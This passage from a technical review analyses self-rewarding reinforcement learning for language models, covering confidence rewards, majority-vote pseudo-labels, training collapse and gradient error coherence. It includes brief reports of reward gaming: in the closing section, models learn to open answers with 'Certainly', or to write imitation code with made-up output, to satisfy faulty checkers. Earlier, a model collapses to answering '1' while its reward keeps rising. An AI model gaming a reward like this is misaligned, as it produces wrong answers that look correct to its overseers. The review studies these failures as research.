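Suppose the model writes "Canberra" as two tokens with probabilities of 0.75 and 0.96, and the second most likely tokens at those positions have probabilities of 0.15 and 0.02. The gaps are 0.60 and 0.94, and the score is their mean, 0.77. Unlike self-certainty, this score leaves out the reasoning before the answer and all tokens below the top two at each position.

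The ranking was useful in the instruction-tuned Gemma 2. Choosing the most confident of ten answers, without any training, raised its GSM8K accuracy from 85.6% to 89.2%. A reward model trained only on Gemma's rankings of its own answers picked the better solution in 81% of the mathematical pairs in RewardBench. The results for calibration are mixed:

| Model and test | Accuracy: before / PPO / DPO | ECE: before / PPO / DPO |
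|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B, MultiArith | 79.4% / 78.1% / 71.6% | 0.208 / 0.184 / 0.251 |
| Qwen 7B, GSM8K | 53.7% / 58.6% / 50.7% | 0.429 / 0.419 / 0.382 |
| Gemma 2, MultiArith | 98.1% / 98.8% / 96.1% | 0.074 / 0.078 / 0.105 |
| Gemma 2, GSM8K | 85.6% / 88.1% / 84.7% | 0.122 / 0.125 / 0.174 |
| Gemma 2, ARC Easy | 97.0% / 97.0% / 97.1% | 0.161 / 0.051 / 0.188 |
| Phi-2, CommonsenseQA | 54.5% / 61.1% / 59.8% | 0.251 / 0.196 / 0.309 |

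MultiArith consists of simple arithmetic problems, and the last two tests are multiple-choice. With PPO, ECE fell in four of the six rows and rose slightly in the two mathematics rows for Gemma. With DPO, it rose in five of the six. DPO keeps increasing the odds of preferred answers over rejected ones, which may be why it did worse than PPO with the same kind of ranking.

Even the improvements on GSM8K are doubtful. A model that was 100% confident in every answer would have an ECE equal to its error rate. Before training, both models were better calibrated than such a model, with an ECE of 0.429 and an error rate of 0.463 for Qwen, and 0.122 and 0.144 for Gemma. After PPO, both were slightly worse, with an ECE of 0.419 and an error rate of 0.414 for Qwen, and 0.125 and 0.119 for Gemma. Qwen's ECE fell because the model answered more questions correctly.

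Gemma's large improvement on ARC Easy, where ECE fell from 0.161 to 0.051, came from correcting underconfidence rather than overconfidence. Confidence cannot exceed 1, so overconfidence can add no more to ECE than the share of wrong answers. Gemma got only 3% of these questions wrong, so at least 0.13 of its initial ECE came from underconfidence, which a reward for confidence should reduce. (The paper lists this Gemma model at 2 billion parameters in one place and 9 billion in another.) For Phi-2, accuracy rose by 6.7 points and ECE fell by 5.5, so higher accuracy can account for the whole improvement.

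Gemma is also the only one of the three models that had gone through preference tuning. Microsoft released Phi-2 without it, and DeepSeek made the Qwen model by supervised fine-tuning on the output of its larger model R1. Van Niekerk and colleagues give one example of a wrong answer on which confidence fell from 0.993 to 0.712, but none of their averages shows RLSF reducing overconfidence that preference tuning had caused. The results do show that training a tuned model on its own ranking of answers can improve its accuracy, at least on GSM8K.

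### Comparing answers in more detail

Two methods from 2026 try to stop confidence rewards from reinforcing wrong answers. Selective Internal Feedback (SIF), by Lu and colleagues, still uses self-certainty but doesn't rely on its average over the whole answer, because a few extremely certain tokens can raise the average of an answer that is uncertain elsewhere. SIF sorts each answer's tokens from most to least certain, divides them into ten windows, and averages self-certainty within each window. One answer beats another if it scores higher in at least eight of the ten windows. An answer gets a reward of 1 if it beats at least three-quarters of the others. SIF ignores answers that are too short, and skips a question if all the remaining answers have the same reward.

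On Qwen3-1.7B, SIF raised average accuracy over the twelve tests from 39.2% before training to 45.3% at the end, while Intuitor reached 43.5% at its best. When Lu and colleagues instead gave a reward of 1 to the two most self-certain answers in each group, validation accuracy peaked at 75.9% and then fell to 6.1%. Ignoring short answers did not reproduce SIF's results either.

SIF still improved the base model more than the tuned one. By the end of training, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the base model, had gained 15.2 points and Llama 3.2 3B Instruct had gained 1.5. SIF also still rewards a wrong answer if the model is more certain of it than of the other answers in nearly every window. Lu and colleagues do not report whether the trained models were calibrated.

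### Adding a few verified solutions

HyTuning, which Ma, Lee and colleagues (2026) present in *Less Data Approximates More*, brings back some labels. It trains on 3,000 unlabelled questions with Intuitor's reward, and on 100 verified solutions with ordinary supervised fine-tuning. For each question with a verified solution, it also samples answers from the model and measures how much the reasoning in each one increases the probability of its final answer:

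P = average over reasoning steps of max(0, log p(after the step) − log p(before the step))

If the probability of the answer goes from 0.2 to 0.4, then 0.3, then 0.9, the three terms are 0.69, 0 and 1.10, and P is 0.60. If it stays at 0.9 throughout, P is zero. HyTuning converts P to a weight w between 0 and a cap of at most 1, then multiplies the confidence objective by w and the supervised objective by 1 − w. When the reasoning adds nothing to the model's confidence, training relies on the verified solution instead.

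This could suit a tuned model that is nearly certain of its answer before it starts reasoning, because P would be small and training would rely on the verified solution. But P can be zero for a right answer, and high for a wrong one if reasoning has made the model more confident in it. Ma and colleagues therefore treat a low P as a warning but do not take a high P as proof of sound reasoning. They did not compare base and tuned versions of the same model.

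Starting from Qwen2.5-3B, HyTuning reached an average accuracy of 54.1% on three cybersecurity tests and MMLU, compared with 49.4% for Intuitor and 47.8% for supervised training on the 100 solutions alone. Its effect on the most confident answers was larger. Ma and colleagues summarised the error rate among the top 20%, 10% and 5% of answers on one cybersecurity test, using a confidence measure that neither method had trained on (lower is better):

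| | Top 20% | Top 10% | Top 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 51.2 | 60.4 | 65.0 |
| Intuitor | 24.9 | 25.4 | 28.3 |
| HyTuning | 17.2 | 11.8 | 6.8 |

Intuitor's answers became slightly less reliable towards the top of the confidence ranking, so a stricter filter would have made its pseudo-labels worse, whereas it would have improved HyTuning's. But when the ranking used self-certainty, the measure that both methods reward, HyTuning's score was about 12 at every cut-off, so a stricter filter didn't help.

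Ma and colleagues want a model's most confident answers to be right more often than the rest, a property they call confidence faithfulness. Because this depends only on how the answers rank by confidence, a model can have the property and still be far too sure of itself. For example, 4 of HyTuning's 25 most confident answers on that test were wrong.

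## Majority votes as training labels

Self-consistency means sampling a model several times and taking its most common answer. This is often more accurate than using a single answer, because correct solutions reach the same answer while mistakes tend to produce different ones. Huang and colleagues used these majority answers as fine-tuning labels for PaLM, a base model. In 2025, Zuo and colleagues introduced test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), which uses them to compute a reward. A vote depends only on which answer is most frequent, so it can still be right when preference tuning has greatly inflated the model's confidence. But the vote is wrong if tuning has made a wrong answer the most common one, and training on votes pushes the model towards giving the most common answer every time, whether or not it is right.

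### How a vote becomes a reward

TTRL (test-time reinforcement learning) uses the simple majority reward described earlier. In the setup used by He and colleagues, the model samples a group of solutions to each question, eight in most of their experiments. The most frequent final answer becomes the pseudo-label, and GRPO or a similar algorithm reinforces the solutions that match it. The method got its name because it was originally used to train the model on the same questions it had to answer. The same reward also works on ordinary training questions.

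If the right answer is 15 but seven of the eight samples end in 12, GRPO gives each wrong solution an advantage of +0.38 and the one right solution an advantage of −2.65.

A wrong label does less harm when the sampled answers are scattered. If three of eight samples give the wrong answer 12 and the other five give five different wrong answers, 12 becomes the label, but five of the eight rewards still match what an answer key would have given. If seven samples give 12 and one gives another wrong answer, only one reward matches. He et al. call the share of correct rewards the reward accuracy. A tuned model whose samples resemble each other loses much of this protection.

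### What sharpening does to a vote

Suppose tuning multiplies every answer's log-probability by 2.5 and rescales the probabilities to sum to 1, a distortion that a temperature of 2.5 would undo. Answer shares of 60%, 25% and 15% then become 87%, 10% and 3%. The majority answer stays the same, but a filter that accepts vote shares above 80% now accepts this label, which it would have rejected before tuning. If the original shares were calibrated, 40% of such labels are wrong. Weights based on vote share also become closer to equal, as they do with other kinds of inflated confidence.

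Even with a quota, sharpening can change which questions are selected, because it can change how they rank by the leading answer's share. For example, one question might have answer shares of 50%, 45% and 5%, and another might have a leading answer at 45% and eleven others at 5% each. After the same sharpening, the first question's leading answer has 56% and the second's has 96%, so the second question now ranks higher. The leading answer to each question stays the same.

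The vote itself fails when tuning makes a wrong answer more likely than the right one, and sharpening can do this if it acts on whole solutions. Suppose a model reaches the right answer through six different solutions, each with probability 10%, and a wrong answer through one solution with probability 40%. The right answer wins the vote by 60% to 40%. Squaring the probability of each solution and rescaling gives the wrong answer 73%, because all of its probability is in one solution. Preference tuning changes the probabilities of whole responses, so this can happen even if the wrong answer is never rewarded.

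### Errors that more samples cannot fix

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, split the error of a vote into two parts. Population-majority bias means that the model's most probable answer is wrong, so a wrong answer would win even with unlimited samples. Sampling variation means that an answer other than the most probable one wins because the sample is limited.

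For a question with two possible answers, let ρ be the probability that a sample is right, and m the number of samples. The chance that the vote differs from the model's true majority is at most

exp(−2m(ρ − ½)²)

which shrinks quickly as m grows. If ρ is above ½, the chance of a wrong label shrinks with it. If ρ is below ½, a wrong label becomes nearly certain. The exact chances of a wrong label are as follows, with the last column applying the sharpening from the earlier example:

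| Probability of a right sample | 9 samples | 33 samples | 101 samples | 9 samples, sharpened model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 27% | 12% | 2% | 6% |
| 0.4 | 73% | 88% | 98% | 94% |

Like taking more samples, sharpening makes votes more reliable on questions where the model leans towards the right answer and less reliable where it leans towards a wrong one. Counting the votes doesn't reveal which case applies, and Wang and colleagues conclude that correcting the bias generally requires outside supervision.

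The limit appears in ordinary voting, without any training. He and colleagues took majority votes over answers sampled from the base model Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on the 30 problems of AIME 2024. Accuracy rose from 28.1% with two samples to 38.4% with 32, then fell to 37.3% with 1,024.

### Why training ends in unanimity

He and colleagues proved that training on votes can drive the model to a single answer. Let p be the total probability of all solutions that end in the majority answer. By the exp(reward/β) formula for the best distribution under a reward and a drift penalty, a reward of 1 for the majority answer multiplies its odds by e^(1/β):

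p → p·e^(1/β) / (p·e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

Suppose β is 1, a wrong answer leads with 40%, and the right answer has 35%. If every update reached its optimum, the shares would change as follows:

| | Start | First optimum | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, leading answer | 40% | 64% | 83% | 93% |
| Right answer | 35% | 21% | 10% | 4% |
| Other answers | 25% | 15% | 7% | 3% |

Real updates don't fully reach their optimum, so the theorem assumes that each one covers at least some fixed fraction of the distance to it. It also assumes that the majority answer never changes. Under these assumptions, p converges to 1, and the gap between p and 1 eventually shrinks by a constant factor per step, which is e^(−1/β) if every update reaches its optimum. The final model gives only solutions that end in the initial majority answer, and their relative probabilities are the same as at the start.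 The proof holds whether or not that answer is correct.

In the proof, the penalty is based on drift from the model as it was before each update, so it never pulls the model back to its starting point. If drift were always measured from the original model, the wrong answer in the table would settle at 64%. In practice, measuring from the original model makes little difference, because developers set β very low. He et al. tried a β of 0.005, at which the formula multiplies the odds by e²⁰⁰, and found that the penalty delayed collapse by only about 40 steps.

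The assumptions were checked by training a model on four mathematics problems, one at a time, with 1,024 samples per step. On each problem, the same answer led throughout, starting with between 7% and 15% of the samples and reaching between 98.5% and 99.8% after 50 steps.

With eight samples instead of 1,024, an answer that leads with 7% will often lose the vote, so the assumption of a stable majority is doubtful early in training. Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *The Race Is Decided Early!*, studied this phase. When two answers are close at the start, the luck of the first few groups of samples puts one of them ahead, and the reward then widens its lead. In a simulated question with ten options and groups of eight, the runner-up won 30% of the time. For a simple model with a separate parameter for each answer, they proved that the runner-up's chance tends to

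Φ( −gap / (σ√η) )

as the training step η shrinks. Here Φ is the normal distribution function, the gap is the difference in log-probability at the start, and σ measures the noise of the votes. Larger steps therefore leave more to chance. In a real network the answers share parameters, so an update to one answer also shifts the others and can favour one of the two leaders.

In experiments on multiple-choice questions, Hwang and colleagues counted a question as decided once an answer reached 95%. They kept training the model on 1,792 decided questions, for 300 steps in all, and no other answer overtook the winner. The theorem's assumption therefore holds once an answer has a clear lead. Before that, training can turn a near-tie between a right and a wrong answer into near-certainty about either.

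### Accuracy rises and then falls

He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 mathematics problems and tested it on three competitions. At first, training on majority votes matched or beat training with an answer key. Then accuracy fell while the vote reward, which equals the average vote share, kept rising.

In a comparison of five rewards, training failed in different ways. Models trained with voting or self-certainty declined slowest and did not collapse within one pass through the data. Rewarding the probability of the whole solution led to very short answers, because every extra token lowers that probability. The two entropy rewards, which average over tokens, led to repetitive text, because repeated tokens are easy to predict.

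Better settings delayed the collapse. Voting collapsed within 180 steps with 32 samples per question and within 220 steps with 16, but it lasted the whole pass with eight or fewer. The majority vote of a larger sample matches the model's own preference more closely, so training reinforces that preference faster. Even with the most stable settings He et al. found, training collapsed at around 1,000 steps, or about four passes. They conclude that collapse is inevitable for all such rewards, but this goes slightly beyond their results, since self-certainty with a drift penalty did not collapse in their runs.

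They also trained the same model separately on each of 25 problems, using the average log-probability of a solution as the reward. On 22 of them, training raised the model's confidence but didn't change whether its most likely answer was correct. On two others the answer went from wrong to right, and on one it went from right to wrong.

On AIME 2024, the majority vote of Qwen2.5-Math-7B over 1,024 samples was right on 50.8% of questions. After TTRL on the same questions, a single sample was right 68.1% of the time. Training that only sharpened each question separately could never beat the starting model's majority vote, so learning from some questions must have helped with others. A theorem about one question can't account for this.

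### Small training sets

He and colleagues trained the same base model for 600 steps on sets of 32 to 16,384 problems. Training stayed stable with 128 or fewer problems and collapsed with 512 or more. The outcomes for 32 and 512 problems held across three random seeds. The model also drifted less than half as far from its starting point with 32 problems as with 512, so He and colleagues suggest that, on the small set, the model memorises a few answers without changing much else.

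A more extreme test used 32 problems on which the majority was almost always wrong. After 100 steps, none of the labels was right, but accuracy still rose on two competitions outside the training set. Correct labels cannot explain that gain, though wrong labels on different questions can partly cancel each other out.

He and colleagues therefore recommend voting for test-time training, where the set is small. But their extreme test shows only that accuracy holds up on *other* questions. The model had settled on wrong answers to the 32 problems it trained on, and in test-time training the model is evaluated on the same problems it trains on. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on the 30 problems of AIME 2025, where its initial accuracy was 0.8%. Almost all the labels were wrong from the start. During training, the majority answer's share of the votes climbed towards 1, and accuracy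 on the same problems fell to zero.

### A model that answers "1"

The theorem describes collapse on one question at a time. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recorded a collapse across all questions at once in *Don't Peek at the Answer*. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on 7,500 problems from MATH with majority voting. By the end, the model answered "1" to nearly every problem, which was correct for only about 2.4% of them. Accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4%, while the average reward rose from 1.354 to 1.996.

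The reasoning could still be right. In one example, the task is to find the sum of the positions of a curve's two vertical asymptotes. The model correctly solves the quadratic to get −2/3 and −1, adds them to get −5/3, and then writes that the answer is 1.

Ye and colleagues attribute this to the parameters that all questions share. When an answer wins the vote on one question, the update makes it more likely, partly by strengthening a general bias towards it. The bias makes the answer slightly more likely on every other question, so it wins more votes, which strengthens the bias again. A penalty on drift from the starting model does little to stop this, because the penalty is summed over tokens and the final answer has only a few. In their measurements, the answer tokens drifted sharply, while the reasoning tokens drifted much more slowly.

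A stronger model delays this failure but does not prevent it. With Qwen3-14B-Base, training on majority votes first raised accuracy from 76.3% to 79.8%, but accuracy had fallen to 75.1% by the end of ten passes.

### Votes from base models and tuned models

He and colleagues compared models at different stages of training, using the same vote reward and the same 17,000 problems:

| Model | Earlier training | Result |
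|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | base | unanimous by step 180 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | instruct | unanimous by step 180 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | base with extra mathematics | vote share stayed between 0.3 and 0.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | supervised, on output from R1 | vote share stayed between 0.3 and 0.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | base | collapsed by step 40 |
| OctoThinker 8B | Llama base with extra mathematics | collapsed later |
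| Llama 3.1 Tulu 3 8B SFT | supervised | collapsed later still |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | instruct | collapsed last |

In He and colleagues' main comparison, fine-tuned models stayed stable longer than base models in both the Qwen and Llama families, but neither fine-tuned model had gone through preference tuning. For Qwen, they compare DeepSeek's distilled model with Qwen2.5-1.5B, but DeepSeek built it from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which was just as stable without any fine-tuning. The extra mathematics training may therefore explain the whole difference. The Llama models do share a base model, so their difference in stability is better evidence that supervised fine-tuning helps.

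The two instruct models had gone through preference tuning. One became unanimous as quickly as its base model and the other took longer than its base model, so preference tuning did not speed up collapse in either family. The base models in the main comparison also began with higher entropy and collapsed sooner. This fits poorly with Zhang and colleagues' conclusion, based on blending base and instruct models, that confidence rewards need high initial entropy.

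He et al. propose using the training step at which a model collapses to test how well its confidence matches correctness. They define collapse as reward accuracy dropping below 1%. Across seven models, those that collapsed later tended to gain more from ordinary RLVR, and the test used 5.6 times fewer tokens than the full training. Measuring reward accuracy requires an answer key, although they say the test doesn't need one.

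The broadest evidence on tuned models comes from Wang and colleagues, who trained five instruct models on each of six tests and measured accuracy at the end of a fixed run, not at its best point. Majority voting raised accuracy in 23 of the 30 cases, lowered it in four, and collapsed in three. RENT, which rewards low entropy, raised accuracy in only seven cases and collapsed in eleven. RENT's developers had reported gains in every case they tried, so the settings or the stopping point must matter a great deal. In this comparison, though, agreement between answers was a far more robust reward on tuned models than certainty about tokens.

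Even when voting raises accuracy, it narrows what the model can do. Ye and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 3B Instruct on the questions of five mathematics tests and reported two figures for each, the accuracy of a single sample and the share of questions with at least one right answer among 4 to 16 samples. These are the averages over the five tests:

| | Single sample right | At least one sample right |
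|---|---|---|
| Before training | 27.6% | 46.3% |
| Majority vote | 33.2% | 37.0% |
| With answer tokens masked | 34.2% | 44.0% |

Voting made single samples more accurate, but the model stopped finding many right answers that it used to find occasionally. Ye and colleagues write that voting lowered average accuracy here, but their average combines the two columns. On AIME 2024, both figures were 6.7% after training because the model got two of the 30 problems right every time and never solved the other 28.

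### Gentler updates and masked answers

The last row of the table is OM-GRPO, Ye and colleagues' own method. It still computes the reward from the votes, but leaves the final answer's tokens out of the update, so training can change the answer only by changing the reasoning. Each solution's reward is the share of votes its answer received, instead of 1 or 0. To make that share more reliable, the model reads pairs of its solutions and gives a short answer after each pair, which adds votes without new reasoning.

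Masking prevents the collapse, which returned when Ye and colleagues removed it. Training remained stable when the answer tokens had a quarter of their normal weight, but it declined slowly at half and collapsed rapidly at three-quarters. In ordinary training, OM-GRPO averaged 43.3% over nine tests on Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 41.4% for voting and 43.9% for an answer key. On Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, the only tuned model, the three figures were 31.2%, 30.9% and 31.5%. These comparisons use the best checkpoint for any method that collapsed, so they understate the benefit of a stable run. Masking doesn't correct a wrong majority, however, and solutions that lead to a popular wrong answer still receive more reward than the others.

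Wang and colleagues instead reduce the influence of weak votes. Their method, PC-Dr.DPO, pairs solutions that have the winning answer with solutions that don't, and trains on the pairs with a variant of DPO. When the winning answer has a low share of the votes, the method concentrates on pairs in which the model already ranks the solution with that answer higher. Those pairs produce small updates, so the model changes less. On Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, this adjustment raised accuracy from 42.0% to 45.8% on AMC problems and from 72.3% to 73.3% on MATH500.

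Wang and colleagues report that PC-Dr.DPO beat the best of three rival methods in 18 of 30 cases and tied it in six, though in two of those ties every method collapsed. The method treats vote share as a sign of reliability, so inflated confidence weakens it. When a tuned model's samples are nearly unanimous, hardly any vote looks unreliable. They acknowledge that a decisive wrong majority would appear highly reliable.

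### Abstaining and buying labels

A more direct defence is to discard the wrong labels. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) did this with an answer key in *When Self-Belief Misleads*, and training became stable, so the wrong labels were the main cause of the collapse. Without a key, researchers have to guess which labels to discard.

CARE obtains true labels for 20% of the questions and trains two small classifiers on them. The first uses the model's internal activations and the spread and length of its answers to estimate whether a majority vote is correct. CARE keeps a fixed share of the votes, choosing those that look most reliable. For the remaining questions, the second classifier estimates how much a true label would change the GRPO update. The change is largest when the correct answer is a strong runner-up to a wrong one. CARE obtains true labels for the questions with the largest estimated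 change and drops the rest.

Wang, Lu and colleagues compared it with other uses of votes and labels on three base models. The figures are averages over six mathematics tests:

| | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 14.9% | 14.7% | 25.4% |
| Votes only | 23.2% | 32.0% | 36.5% |
| Votes, plus labels for a random 20% | 22.9% | 32.2% | 35.5% |
| CARE, labels for a chosen 20% | 25.7% | 37.1% | 43.6% |
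| Labels for all questions | 26.7% | 41.1% | 44.6% |

Adding labels for a random 20% of the questions made almost no difference and did not prevent collapse. Training on those labels alone worked better than combining them with majority votes on the other 80%. So when many votes are wrong, using none of them can work better than using them all.

CARE should tolerate inflated confidence fairly well because it keeps a quota of votes instead of applying a threshold, and uses true labels to learn which votes to trust. It also refits its classifiers as the model changes. But the main results come from base models, so it is less clear how much this helps on a preference-tuned model.

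### Checking the answer

Voting is unnecessary when a tool can check the answer. Examples from He and colleagues include programs that can be run against tests, integrals that a computer can check numerically, and proofs in a formal language. Such a checker doesn't become less accurate as the model grows more confident, but it is available only where checking is much easier than solving.

The model also checked its own answers in Countdown, a game in which a player combines given numbers to reach a target. Solutions are hard to find but easy to check. The model wrote an expression, then judged in a separate prompt whether it met the rules, and this judgment set the reward. This worked much better than rewarding the average log-probability of the solution. Reward accuracy fell at first as the model found wrong answers that passed its own check, then recovered and stayed above 0.5.

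The post-trained model had the advantage here. Qwen3-1.7B started above 60% accuracy and rose past 80% with either of two checking prompts, while its base version succeeded with only one. Post-training improves a model's ability to follow checking instructions, regardless of its effect on calibration.

A reward model can fail as badly as a majority vote. When Ye and colleagues replaced the vote with reward models trained to grade mathematical reasoning, accuracy on validation problems fell from around 53% to almost zero within about 40 steps.

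## When wrong self-made labels cancel out

Training a model on its own majority votes can improve it even when most of those votes are wrong. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, trained Qwen3-4B-Base on mathematics problems, rewarding answers that matched the majority vote of 16 samples. At the start, the vote was right on about a third of the problems. After 20 steps, the accuracy of single answers to the hardest MATH-500 problems had risen from 18.5% to 37.4%. Almost none of these problems were in the training data. The majority votes on them also improved, with 13 of the 66 wrong votes becoming right and 3 of the 68 right votes becoming wrong.

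Voting on one question can only sharpen its answers, so these repairs must come from training on other questions. Wilson and colleagues explain them with error coherence, the degree to which wrong labels on different questions push the model's parameters in the same direction. If the pushes are unrelated, they mostly cancel out, no matter how many labels are wrong.

### One update for many questions

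For each question, GRPO computes a gradient, the direction in which to change the parameters so that better-rewarded answers become more likely. It adds up the gradients of all questions in the batch and uses the sum to update the parameters. Since all questions share these parameters, each question's gradient also affects the answers to the others.

On Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small step along a question's own gradient changed the model's output on that question only 1.7 to 1.9 times as much as a step along another question's gradient. In a large batch, the other questions therefore dominate. This is the share of the change in a question's output that came from its own gradient:

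| Questions in the batch | 8 | 16 | 64 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 9.8% | 3.4% | 0.38% | 0.13% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 3.4% | 0.86% | 0.18% | 0.09% |
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 29.7% | 25.7% | 0.83% | not measured |

The share is below 1% for all three models only in batches of 64 or more. These percentages also understate a question's own influence, because the measure grows with the square of the step. A step one-tenth as long produced about a hundredth of the change, so a share of 0.38% corresponds to about 6% of the size of the shift.

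That is still small, and a second measurement is consistent with it. For 76 questions from the first batch on which the vote was wrong, Wilson and colleagues measured how well the whole update matched the gradient that the true label would have given. The other questions contributed 0.075 to this match, and the question's own wrong label contributed 0.007. They estimated that the update made the right answer more likely on 82% of the 76.

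### Shrinkage and misdirection

Let G be the update from true labels and V the update from votes on the same samples. Wilson and colleagues split V into a part along G and a part at right angles to it:

V = (1 − β)·G + E

Shrinkage, β, is the fraction of the true update lost when training on votes. Misdirection, R, is the length of E divided by the length of G. If true labels would move the model 10 units north and votes move it 9 north and 3 east, β is 0.1, R is 0.3, and the two updates are about 18° apart. Shrinkage mainly slows training, much as a lower learning rate would, while misdirection changes what the model learns.

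On average, random reward errors shrink the update but don't change its direction. If each reward of 0 or 1 flips with probability ε, a right answer earns 1 − ε on average and a wrong one earns ε, so the gap between them falls from 1 to 1 − 2ε. Only this gap matters when the algorithm subtracts the group's average reward, so with 20% flips the expected update has 60% of its original length. The errors can still misdirect the update from a single batch, but this effect fades as the batch grows.

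It fades because of how unrelated errors add up. A person who takes 100 steps in random directions typically ends up about 10 steps from the start, while 100 steps in one direction lead 100 steps away. Likewise, incoherent errors grow as the square root of the batch size. True gradients share a direction, so in large batches their sum grows in proportion to batch size. The exact relation is

R² = ε · (s_e² / s_g²) · [1 + (εB − 1)·ρ_e] / [1 + (B − 1)·ρ_g]

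where B is the number of questions, ε is now the share of questions with a wrong label, and s_e and s_g are the typical sizes of the errors and the true gradients. The average alignment between pairs of errors is ρ_e, which measures error coherence, and ρ_g is the same for true gradients.

Suppose half the labels are wrong, errors are as large as true gradients, and ρ_g is 0.022, as measured on questions that Qwen3-4B-Base's vote got right. Misdirection is then as follows:

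| Questions in the batch | 16 | 256 | 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated errors (ρ_e = 0) | 0.61 | 0.28 | 0.07 |
| Errors as coherent as the true gradients (ρ_e = 0.022) | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.50 |

No batch size brings the second row below 0.5.

On Qwen3-4B-Base, the errors from voting had an alignment of 0.0002 to 0.0004, similar to that of random rewards. The sum of these errors grew roughly as the square root of the batch size (an exponent of 0.50 to 0.52). For true gradients, the exponent rose from 0.58 in small batches to 0.87 in batches of about 150. On the three models in the first table, the shared part of the true gradients outweighed the part specific to each question once a batch had more than 37 to 66 questions.

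This crossover may come later in other set-ups. In *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), the size of the average gradient scaled as batch size to the power of −0.47 for batches between 256 and 2,048, close to the −0.5 expected from pure noise. This supports the square-root rule, but also suggests that noise still outweighed the signal at batch sizes common in practice.

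### A cosine corrected for noise

The cosine between two updates is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and negative if they point in opposing directions. Even with true labels, updates from two sets of questions had cosines of only 0.37 to 0.84, because much of each gradient is specific to its question. A low cosine between updates from votes and from true labels could therefore come from the choice of questions alone.

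To correct for this, Wilson and colleagues split the questions into random halves and measured three cosines: votes on one half against true labels on the other (X), true labels against true labels (Y), and votes against votes (Z). The corrected cosine is

c = X / √(Y·Z)

For Qwen3-1.7B-Base, this is 0.834 / √(0.842 × 0.831) = 0.997. Votes on one half agree with true labels on the other half about as well as each kind of label agrees with itself. The ratio estimates how closely the two updates would point in the same direction with unlimited questions. Sampling error can push it slightly above 1, and it does not measure shrinkage.

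Across five models, the corrected cosine for voting was between 0.997 and 1.013. The estimates are less precise for the two tuned Llama models. The 95% interval for Llama 3.2 3B Instruct runs from 0.92 to 1.07, and a true value of 0.92 would mean an angle of 23°.

These figures also leave out questions on which every sample earned the same true reward, 92 of the 256 in Qwen3-4B-Base's first batch. True labels produce no update on those questions, but votes often do. Including them left the corrected cosine near 1 (0.985) but raised misdirection in that batch from 0.43 to 0.75.

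### Equal error rates, opposite results

The most direct test holds the error rate constant and changes only which rewards are wrong. Wilson and colleagues either flipped rewards at random or used a length rule that flipped the longest correct and the shortest incorrect answers. The rule favours short answers on every question. They computed these and several other rewards on the same samples from Qwen3-1.7B-Base, before any training:

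| Reward | Wrong rewards | Error coherence (× 1,000) | Corrected cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random flips, 20% | 20.4% | 1.2 | 1.011 |
| Length rule, 20% | 20.4% | 42.8 | 0.287 |
| Random flips, 30% | 30.8% | 0.2 | 1.036 |
| Length rule, 30% | 31.4% | 42.0 | −0.129 |
| Majority vote | 7.5% | 0.3 | 0.997 |
| Self-certainty vote | 23.3% | 1.6 | 0.975 |
| Learned reward model | – | 54.3 | 0.982 |
| Intuitor | – | 48.5 | 0.902 |
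| Intuitor, controlled for length | – | 41.6 | 0.969 |

When about 20% of the rewards are wrong, random flips don't change the direction of the update, but the length rule turns it by 73°. At about 30%, the length rule turns the update slightly more than 90° from the true direction.

The self-certainty vote rewards the answer with the highest combined self-certainty instead of the most frequent one. The corrected cosines of this vote, the reward model and Intuitor are all close to 1 but reliably below it. These rewards favour a certain kind of answer on every question, and larger batches cannot remove that bias.

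However, a reward's error coherence is only a rough guide to how far it deviates. The reward model has the highest coherence in the table but deviates by only 11°, because the size of the errors also matters. The self-certainty vote deviates by 13°, although its coherence is barely above that of random flips.

Intuitor, which rewards self-certainty directly, was the only one of these confidence rewards that Wilson and colleagues compared across all five models:

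| Model | Intuitor | Controlled for length |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 0.950 | 0.941 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 0.902 | 0.969 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, base | 0.536 | 0.959 |
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 0.855 | 0.786 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0.883 | 0.756 |

After the correction for length, the update based on confidence points about 40° away from the true update on the tuned Llama models and 14° to 20° away on the Qwen base models. Damage to the ranking from preference tuning could explain this difference, but so could the model family equally well, because every tuned model here is a Llama and every base model is a Qwen.

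Actual training also uses the uncorrected reward, and the tuned models do better with it than Qwen2.5-7B. However, in experiments by Zhao and colleagues at a low learning rate, that base model reached the same MATH500 accuracy with Intuitor as with an answer key. So a poor direction at the start can still lead to a good result.

### Faulty rewards over a full run

Full training runs show a similar contrast. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, trained two models on sums of decimal numbers with deliberately faulty checkers. Some checkers made random errors, and others accepted any answer that contained a particular word. These are the accuracies on new sums:

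| Checker | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | Olmo 3 7B |
|---|---|---|
| No errors | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects half of right answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Accepts anything with "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything with "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

When the shared error rewarded "Certainly", the models learned to open with that word but mostly kept reasoning correctly. Once nearly every answer earned full reward, the reward could do little to improve them further. When the error rewarded "python", they wrote imitation code with made-up output. So a shared error does the most damage when the behaviour it rewards tends to come with wrong answers.

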